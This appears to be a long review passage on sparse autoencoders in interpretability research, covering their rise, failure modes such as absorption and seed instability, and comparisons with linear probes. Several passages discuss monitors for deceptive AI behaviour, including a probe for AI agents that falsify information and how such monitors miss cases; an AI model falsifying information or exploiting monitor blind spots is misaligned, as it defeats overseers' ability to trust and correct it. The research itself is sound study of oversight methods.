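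The basic method didn't depend on the superposition story either. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite 2018 work by Trifonov and others that learned sparse, interpretable representations of sentences, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge a significant amount of earlier dictionary learning on neural network activations. The method existed for years without attracting many researchers, and it's unclear why. They may have lacked the superposition story as a reason to use it, but the language models of 2018 were also far less capable, and far fewer people worried about what went on inside them.

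Researchers also had a reason besides superposition to search for directions. Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, traces SAEs to a problem that Chris Olah's team at Anthropic met when it moved from image classifiers to transformers. The layers of a transformer read from and add to a shared vector, the residual stream. The individual numbers in this vector have no special status, so there are no neurons for a researcher to start from. Anyone studying the residual stream therefore needs a way to choose directions, even if there is no superposition. Superposition adds the reason to look for more directions than the vector has dimensions.

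The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea that the story was enough to bring researchers to SAEs. The LessWrong index has seven posts on SAEs from the twelve months after *Toy Models of Superposition* came out, and five of those are Conjecture's interim report or updates, replications and explanations of it. It has 86 from the twelve months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The toy model was widely available and well regarded in its first year, but only a handful of people took up SAEs. Some delay is normal, since researchers need time to turn an idea into results, but most of those who joined did so only after someone had shown that SAEs produced readable latents in a language model.

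Some researchers also worked on SAEs without being convinced that the story was true. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, a weightless fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used it to work out the principles of the heat engine. Henighan wrote that superposition may very well be disproven and that using it is still "not a fool's errand". Lewis Smith trained SAEs while arguing that the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong, and Marks used them as a kind of clustering. Researchers like these treated the story as a working assumption, so they must also have had other reasons for working on SAEs.

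### Other causes

Striking demonstrations fit the timing best. *Towards Monosemanticity* let readers browse thousands of latents. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether it would work on large models had been a major concern. Anthropic then briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up the latent for it. Anyone could understand that demonstration without knowing what superposition was. The busiest quarter on LessWrong began six weeks later.

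The demonstrations came from Anthropic, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the lab's reputation. Anthropic employed about a third of the profession (17 of perhaps 50 positions), and Olah's group had done much to define it. When that group called a direction promising, people who hoped to work there or publish alongside it had reason to follow. This influence is plausible, but no one has measured it. A fair test would need an equally good demonstration from an unknown group. Conjecture's early report is a poor substitute because its results on a real language model were incomplete.

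Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and to the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". Rigg's list gives this some support, since it marks three of the 17 SAE papers as products of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Rigg didn't recognise every paper's authors, so there may have been more. Nanda ran one of the programme's research streams. But Kantamneni and Engels did their critical work in that stream too, and Nanda suggested one of the checks that undid an apparent success for SAEs. Mentoring can explain why many people took up SAEs at once, and may also explain why several of them turned against SAEs at about the same time.

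Garriga-Alonso says he didn't follow the excitement at its height, so his history is partly a reconstruction. He gives several reasons why enthusiasm turned to discontent. SAEs left about a fifth of the variation in activation vectors unexplained. Lee Sharkey's group abandoned them on theoretical grounds and began decomposing model weights instead. A 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues found that a common way of scoring latents gave similar results for trained and untrained models. He sees DeepMind's announcement as the turning point. Judging by the posting figures, interest seems to have been cooling for two quarters by then, which fits a slow build-up of doubts better than a single turning point. Garriga-Alonso thinks that people who now tell him SAEs don't work have overcorrected.

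Open tools made SAE research easier to join. According to the dates on LessWrong, Callum McDougall published exercises in November 2023, and Marks released a set of trained dictionaries and the code for making them in December. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, was announced in March. A student could then study SAEs without training one. Five of the 38 posts from the peak quarter have GPT-2 in their titles. DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 probably came too late to cause the peak, since early access began only on 19 July, when nine of that month's 17 posts had already appeared. Researchers also build tools for methods that are already popular, so the tools were partly an effect of the rush, but they help explain its breadth. In May 2024, a note on LessWrong called mechanistic interpretability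 one of the "most accessible/hottest" paths in technical AI safety.

Progress on SAEs was also easy to measure. Researchers usually can't put a number on whether an explanation of a neural network is correct, but they can track an SAE's training loss. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic treated this loss, the reconstruction error plus five times the sparsity penalty, as a useful proxy for the quality of a dictionary. The team was "generally excited" by any change to the training method that reliably cut the loss by at least 1 per cent. It admitted that this work hadn't addressed the fact that loss isn't the ultimate objective.

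A metric such as reconstruction error can support a long series of papers, each with a slightly better design. Posts on ProLU, Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Switch and Matryoshka SAEs appeared on LessWrong between April and December 2024. Of the 138 studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, 61 are mainly about designing dictionaries or studying their features, compared with 17 on safety and alignment. Kantamneni and Engels observed that most studies judged SAEs by proxies like reconstruction error, and that few compared them rigorously with standard methods. This made it easy to keep publishing without finding out whether the latents were useful.

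A closely related attraction of SAEs was that they could be scaled. The compute needed to train one grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both takes four times as much compute. Anthropic measured how the loss fell as it used more compute and worked out how best to divide it between latents and training steps, as developers already did for language models. It had raised the number of latents to several million without serious trouble. This made computing power an advantage in interpretability for laboratories that had plenty of it. They could also do work that outsiders couldn't, as one reader remarked in defence of *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

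### Warnings in spring 2024

SAEs had sceptics before the negative results appeared. In April 2024 Lee Sharkey, who had led the early work at Conjecture, published "Sparsify", an agenda for reverse-engineering whole networks with SAEs as a central component. A commenter replied that the agenda seemed to assume that SAEs served their stated purpose well, and offered to bet against it.

The commenter bet that mild tweaks to SAEs would not yield short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75 per cent of a model's training compute. To measure recovery, one would replace a component of the model with its explanation and see how much worse the model performs. If the altered model is only as good as one trained with half the compute, the explanation has recovered 50 per cent. This standard is demanding because, late in training, a small improvement takes a great deal of extra compute,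 so even slight damage to performance equals a large loss of compute.

Sharkey answered that he wasn't convinced SAEs were the final solution, but that they were the best method available for ambitious work of this kind and that science often advances with imperfect methods. His agenda called for something better. The commenter called the ambition a decent bet, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance of full success before AI greatly speeds up research, but worried that the field was "massive" and that many people thought its results were much further along than they were. In the same month, Anthropic described the field as small, with about 50 positions. Both descriptions may be fair if the commenter was counting the many students and volunteers and Anthropic was counting only paid specialists.

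The best-known warning, Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), appeared on the same day as *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Casper, a researcher who had written a long series of posts on interpretability as an engineering discipline, had published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May, with a probability for each. He judged that the paper had fulfilled three. He accepted its identification of safety-relevant features as a proof of concept for a useful task, but judged that it had not found and removed a harmful behaviour in a way that competed with existing methods.

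Casper wrote that the paper had underperformed his expectations, though by his own scoring the miss was small. A prediction with probability p earned 1 − p points if it was fulfilled and lost p points if it wasn't, so the total equals the number fulfilled minus the sum of the probabilities. Three predictions were fulfilled and the total was −0.74, so the probabilities added up to 3.74, which means he had expected between three and four successes. He was more bothered by which results were missing. He saw the paper as the latest in a line of well-chosen examples, with little sign that SAEs could beat other techniques at anything an engineer needed to do.

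He also objected to how Anthropic promoted the work. He thought claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold the findings, and noted that staff posts and a *New York Times* article had accompanied the paper. He had begun to suspect "safety washing", meaning research that earns a company credit for safety without making anything safer. He didn't think SAE research was misguided, and he named a study by Marks and others as a good example of a practical test.

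The replies disagreed more about blame than about the evidence. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding how AI models work. One reader blamed the firm, since Olah and his colleagues had been open about how much remained to be done. Casper called this basically fair, but thought that sweeping claims by researchers had contributed to the misconception. Another reader argued that finding out whether SAEs worked on a large model was important in itself, and that eye-catching results were useful for building excitement about interpretability.

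Others agreed with Casper. One looked at a latent that Anthropic linked to the dangers of advanced AI and found closely related text among its weakest activations. A monitor that raised an alarm only at high activations would miss such text. Another wrote that people had consistently overrated the Anthropic team's work, and that this was especially bad in a field meant to catch subtle and dangerous failures.

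These exchanges bear on the causal question because they took place in public, at the centre of the community, just before the busiest months. LessWrong's editors featured Casper's post. Researchers who took up SAEs that summer could easily have known that comparisons with simpler methods were missing, and many presumably expected them to turn out well. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results had misled them several times, only to disappear once they built a stronger baseline.

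### How to tell the causes apart

The evidence supports a limited role for the story. It gave two small groups their problem and the general form of their method, and most of the field's work on sparse autoencoders came after their results. How much the story mattered to the later researchers is unknown, because nobody appears to have asked them systematically. Asking them now would help little, since the negative results have changed how everyone remembers the period. Applications to MATS and to funders would be better evidence, because applicants had to explain why they wanted to do their projects before they knew how the projects would turn out. The story mattered if the applications from early 2024 mostly discuss superposition and a complete list of features, and it mattered less if they mostly mention Golden Gate Claude, available SAEs or a particular mentor.

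It would also help to know when projects started. Posts and papers appear months after the work begins, which makes it hard to separate the effects of events as close together as the release of the GPT-2 SAEs in February 2024, Neuronpedia in March and *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May. The dates of the first commits in public code repositories would show more precisely which of these events people responded to.

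A third test would compare the effort spent on SAEs with the effort spent on other remedies for superposition. The toy model supported all of them, so researchers following the story should have spread their effort across them, at least until some failed. Demonstrations, tools and a convenient loss function favoured only SAEs. In April 2024 Anthropic was starting a group to explore model architectures that are easier to interpret, but it was smaller than the main teams. That imbalance is weak evidence in Anthropic's case, because the company had already tried to train models without superposition and concluded that it wouldn't work. A similar imbalance would be stronger evidence among researchers elsewhere who hadn't run those experiments.

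Smith later judged that far fewer researchers believed in the strong feature hypothesis than in 2024. If that belief had been the main reason for SAE research, the number of studies should also have dropped, after some delay. The survey's totals for 2025 and 2026 show no drop so far, and most of the recent increase comes from work on speech and images.

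## Do sparse autoencoders find the features the story promised?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were originally meant to recover the features that a language model itself uses. An SAE succeeds if each feature gets a latent that points in the feature's direction and is active on the same inputs. Researchers can't check this directly, because a language model's true features are unknown. Instead, they have worked out where the training objective favours a wrong answer, looked for the resulting errors in real SAEs, and run control experiments on artificial data and random networks.

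### Composition

Smith's example of three colours and three shapes illustrates one such error. The sparsity penalty is lower when a single "red square" latent activates than when separate "red" and "square" latents do, so it favours a dictionary of all nine combinations over one of the six true features.

The drawback of latents for combinations is that the SAE reconstructs new combinations less accurately. Suppose again that the six directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the training data included everything except green circles. An SAE with the six separate latents would reconstruct its first green circle perfectly. To do the same, an SAE with latents for the eight other combinations would need, for example, "green square" plus "red circle" minus "red square", but activations can't be negative. At best it could weakly activate four latents, two for green things of other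 shapes and two for circles of other colours, and it would still miss a third of the vector's squared length.

Real SAEs also have latents that seem to be combinations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Bart Bussmann and others, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one. The second SAE could split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the first SAE's latents weren't the smallest meaningful units, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the parts separately.

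### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues studied what they call absorption, which can happen when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word.

They first produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was also present. After training, latent 1 pointed along the sum of the two features, and latent 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present.

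Absorption occurs because it lowers the sparsity penalty. With the correct latents, features 0 and 1 add an average penalty of 0.25λ + 0.05λ = 0.30λ per input. With absorption, latent 0 is active on only 20 per cent of inputs, and latent 1 is active on 5 per cent at 1.41, the length of the combined vector, so the average penalty is 0.27λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. When the features are independent, feature 1 appears without feature 0 three times out of four, and a merged direction would then give the wrong vector.

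The researchers next tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. They chose first letters as the features because anyone can check the answers. In one SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", which the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with a linear probe for the letter S, but it activated strongly enough to make up for this.

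When the researchers switched off latent 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the experiment, so the model had been relying on that absorbed direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some they had trained on two other small models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a word only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Anyone who read only the texts that most activate latent 6510 would take it for a reliable detector of words starting with S. A latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on some deceptive inputs, and nobody would know which ones.

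Changing the training objective can remove much of the incentive for absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, a 2025 design by Bussmann and colleagues, a small group of latents must reconstruct the activation vector by itself, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. Suppose the smallest group in the toy model contains only latent 0. If that latent is inactive when both features are present, the group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. Over all inputs, this adds 0.05 to the loss, while absorption reduces it by only 0.03λ, and λ was 0.00003 in the toy experiment.

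The small group keeps the latent for the general feature active, but it also pulls that latent away from the feature's true direction. A single latent that has to cover both features reconstructs them best when its direction is tilted towards feature 1, by about 13 degrees in this example.

### Different seeds, different latents

Smith expected that if a model had a true set of features, SAEs would converge on it. One way to test this is to train several SAEs from different random starting weights (seeds) and compare their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder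 directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never reach the matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, so the matches are real, but the threshold is lenient because it accepts directions 45 degrees apart.

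Some of the unmatched latents were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the first latent.

The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when SAEs were smaller, trained for longer, or trained with the traditional sparsity penalty instead of TopK. This may explain why earlier work was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported that its training was robust to the choice of seed, but compared only two.

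In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared from one SAE to another. They used the same threshold of 0.7 but compared only decoder directions. On average, latents reappeared about 75 per cent of the time, but most reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable latents were active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for the difference in frequency.

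Taken together, the unstable latents still occupied a similar part of the activation space across seeds, with fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that SAEs often find the same region and divide it up differently. The weekday circle shows how this could happen. One SAE might cover the circle with six latents spaced 60 degrees apart, and another might use six latents turned by 30 degrees from those. Both sets of directions would reconstruct the circle equally well, and neither would be the true one.

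This makes the instability less worrying for anyone who wants to know what a layer represents in general. But it doesn't support the idea of a single list of features, because the boundaries between features would still depend on the random seed.

### Reconstruction without recovery

SAEs also lose part of every activation vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 160 active latents per token. The reconstructions explained about 85 per cent of the variation at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 89 per cent at a later layer and 80 per cent at a layer of Llama 3 8B. The remaining 11 to 20 per cent may include information the model uses. When Chanin and colleagues ran Gemma with SAEs in place, they added the missing part back to keep the model's output unchanged. This is sensible practice, but it means the latents alone don't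 account for what the model does.

Good reconstruction wouldn't show that an SAE had found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, which served as the true features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set 20 to be active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

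Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this test's distribution, the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a great deal without finding the others. A feature that appears once in 300,000 vectors barely affects the training loss, which makes rare but dangerous features hard to find.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variation. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents for every vector. BatchTopK limits only the average number across a batch.

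The test is hard because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference gives an absent feature a reading nearly half as large as a present one's, so dozens of absent features can look present. But TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions. TopK may not do as well on a language model, where Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than SAEs with the traditional penalty.

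These experiments used independent features, so there was no hierarchy in which a Matryoshka SAE could reduce absorption. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK SAEs again came closest to the true directions, and Matryoshka SAEs were the furthest away. Reducing absorption and recovering most of the features therefore seem to be separate problems.

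### When recovery is possible

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed recovery mathematically. The features have sparsity S and the layer holds Wx, as in the toy model. To keep the problem manageable, they studied an SAE that uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder and has neither biases nor a sparsity penalty. When the SAE's directions are the true ones, its latents read

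z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Even these latents can have the wrong activations. In one example, three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the latents' activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 looks inactive. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers all the features as the sparsity S approaches 1, because two features are then almost never active together. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover features fully unless the features are extremely sparse.

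The SAE is only partly responsible for this. The information is already missing from the activation vector, as with features 1 and 3 in the pentagon. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same vector, so later layers that received only that vector couldn't tell the two cases apart either.

The proof also covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. It assumes that no two feature directions overlap positively, and a space of m dimensions can hold at most 2m such directions. That excludes even the pentagon, where neighbours overlap by 0.309, as well as any layer with many times more features than dimensions. The proof also leaves out the sparsity penalty. Without it, an SAE with 2m latents could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each neuron one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values, which would reveal nothing about the features.

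In experiments with 200 features in 20 dimensions, well beyond what the proof covers, each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity increased. This supports the general point that sparser features are easier to separate. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues proposed giving more weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that hold fewer features. On Pythia 160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better recovery, because SAEs can score well on models that have learned nothing.

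### SAEs on random networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the models' weights from before training. As a control, they also fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

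To score the SAEs, they sampled 100 latents from each and had a language model describe what activated each latent. The language model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the latent. Latents from the random and trained models had similar scores, both far from the noise control. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the random and trained models. Interpretable latents alone therefore don't show that an SAE has uncovered what a model learned, because SAEs also find them in a model that has learned nothing.

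A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, because each position contains one of many possible tokens, and a random network can pass that information along. In a single linear layer, if the input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sparse sum of new directions. An SAE can find those directions and produce a latent for a particular word, even though the network does nothing useful with the word.

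Heap and colleagues found evidence for this in the variety of tokens that activated each latent. Latents from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, the variety increased in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract concepts. The automatic scoring method gives single-word latents high scores because their activity is easy to predict, so the result partly reflects the scoring method and doesn't mean the latents were equally meaningful. The experiment still shows that high scores alone aren't evidence that an SAE has found learned features.

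### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAEs instead of the models. They trained three restricted versions on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder trained normally. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stayed random, and training changed only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

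The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents. For the probing score, the researchers chose the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a language or a positive review, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. For the editing score, they swapped latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about it unchanged. The score averages how well the edits do these two things.

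| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored almost as high as the fully trained one on automatic interpretability, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. But Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. In their own tests across layers, models and designs, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

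The editing scores also make the frozen decoder look closer to the trained SAE than it is. An edit that changed nothing would fail the first part of the test and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. Above that baseline, the frozen decoder gained only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE. At a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the comparison there is almost meaningless.

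The soft-frozen SAE, which did best of the three, is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. Unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves plenty of room to learn, and the encoder was free to learn as well. But when the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

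The frozen encoder result is harder to dismiss, since each latent responds along a random direction. About 30 per cent of these latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7, and the best latent for a concept scored well above chance. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck. A researcher who finds a good latent for sentiment in a trained SAE therefore needs to show that it is better than the best latent from an SAE with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

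### Useful without being true

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space instead of a list of the features the model uses. On this view, SAEs trained with different random seeds divide the same space differently, but the divisions may be equally good, and an SAE is judged by whether it helps with a particular task.

This is a reasonable defence for some purposes. A researcher who wants ideas about what a model represents can take a latent from any one SAE and test the idea by other means, even if another seed would have suggested a different idea. But the defence doesn't help with enumerative safety, because if a third of an SAE's latents don't appear in eight others, the absence of a worrying latent from one SAE is very weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

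Pooling several SAEs helps with the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from independent runs, removed near-duplicates and initialised a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After further training, it explained almost as much of the variation as a standard SAE and had more stable latents. But stable latents aren't necessarily the model's own features. The sparsity penalty favours a latent for "red square" over separate latents for "red" and "square" whatever the seed, so SAEs from many runs could all learn the same wrong latents.

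## Did sparse autoencoders beat linear probes?

An SAE could miss a model's true features and still be useful, but researchers would then have to show what it is useful for. Several groups have tested SAEs on probing, where they can check results against labels. In most of these comparisons, classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did worse than linear probes trained on activation vectors. Researchers still dispute how much this counts against SAEs, which learn their latents without labels.

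### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier. They wanted a task that had objective answers, mattered to other people and gave SAEs a good chance of doing well. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that contain a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. They labeled requests by the user's intent alone, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

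The team hoped SAEs would win on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training data, but didn't expect them to win on data similar to the training data. A dense probe, which uses every number in the activation vector, can easily learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that go with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the property itself. If the harmful examples are shorter, for instance, the probe may learn to detect length. A sparse probe uses only a few latents. If those latents stand for relevant concepts such as danger or violence, the probe has less opportunity to learn spurious correlations.

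The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with ordinary requests from another, Alpaca. The OOD set came from other sources and included harmless prompts that sound harmful. The researchers also added jailbreaks, many based on role play, and harmless instructions that change what a request means, such as asking the model to count the words in a harmful text. They used some of these jailbreaks and instructions for training and others for the OOD test. In total there were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

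They took activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a version of Google's open model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt has many tokens, so they usually used the highest value a probe or latent reached on any token. They scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

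The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't properly separate even the training examples. Probes with more latents, up to 50, did better. With about 20, they fitted the training data and handled similar data almost perfectly, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD set. The sparse probes therefore generalised less well than the dense one, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

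The researchers suspected the comparison was unfair because they had trained their SAEs on general text and not on the model's conversations. So they trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap. In some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe. Adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

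A sparse probe could fail because it uses too few latents, or because the SAE has lost some of the information in the activation vector. To separate these causes, the team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the active latents. On familiar data, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes on the original vectors. On OOD data, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned one. If these are AUROC differences, as they appear to be, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions misranked about one OOD pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the full vectors. So the SAE had lost or weakened information that the probe needed on OOD data.

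An SAE can reconstruct most of a vector and still lose the information a probe uses, because its training loss gives little weight to directions along which the vectors vary little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of an existing linear probe's margin (how clearly the probe separated its two classes). The rest was in the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Removing the 50 latents that seemed most important to the probe changed 32.7 per cent of its predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1 per cent on the original vectors. An explanation based on those latents would therefore describe how the probe classifies reconstructions, not how it classifies the original vectors.

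SAEs could not beat the dense probe by much on DeepMind's task, because the probe was already almost perfect. The team had said in advance that coming close would be enough, provided that the SAE did something different from the baseline. But small differences in AUROC can matter in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects when AI agents falsify information. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of cases, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. A drop of 0.04 or 0.05 from a near-perfect AUROC could therefore make a monitoring system miss many more cases.

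SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The cleaning also helped the dense probes, which would presumably have learned the same patterns and generalised less well without it. The published comparison therefore understates what SAEs contributed, though the team thought it could have found the patterns without them, given more time.

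### The quiver of arrows

A single task may suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, or whether a place is in Manhattan. They used Gemma 2 9B for their main results and repeated the central experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

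To build an SAE probe, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, on those latents. For comparison, they applied five methods to the original activation vectors:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on only the main directions in which the vectors vary;
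- nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees;
- a small neural network.

A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes find a winner by luck. To avoid this, the team used a design it called the "quiver of arrows". It simulates a practitioner who has a set of methods (the arrows), picks the one that does best on validation data, and reports that method's score on separate test data. The team ran this procedure once with the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test score measures what a practitioner gains from having SAEs available. It can be negative, because an SAE probe may do best on the validation data and then do worse on the test data than the baseline it replaced.

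With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers hadn't expected much from SAEs under these conditions. They had more hope for four harder ones, in which there is too little reliable information to train a good dense probe:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | How they compared the methods |
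|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Quiver |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed data | Test examples from a different distribution, on 8 datasets | SAE probe against logistic regression |

The study didn't use the quiver for wrong labels or changed data, because validation results would have been a poor predictor of test results. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of the four conditions, even though the selection procedure picked them for as many as 40 datasets at a time.

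One of the changed datasets shows how a readable latent can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the out-of-distribution version translated the sentences into French. One latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", matched the task perfectly. The latent's AUROC was 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't activate at all on the French phrase. It detected the English wording rather than the concept, and nobody could have known this from its description.

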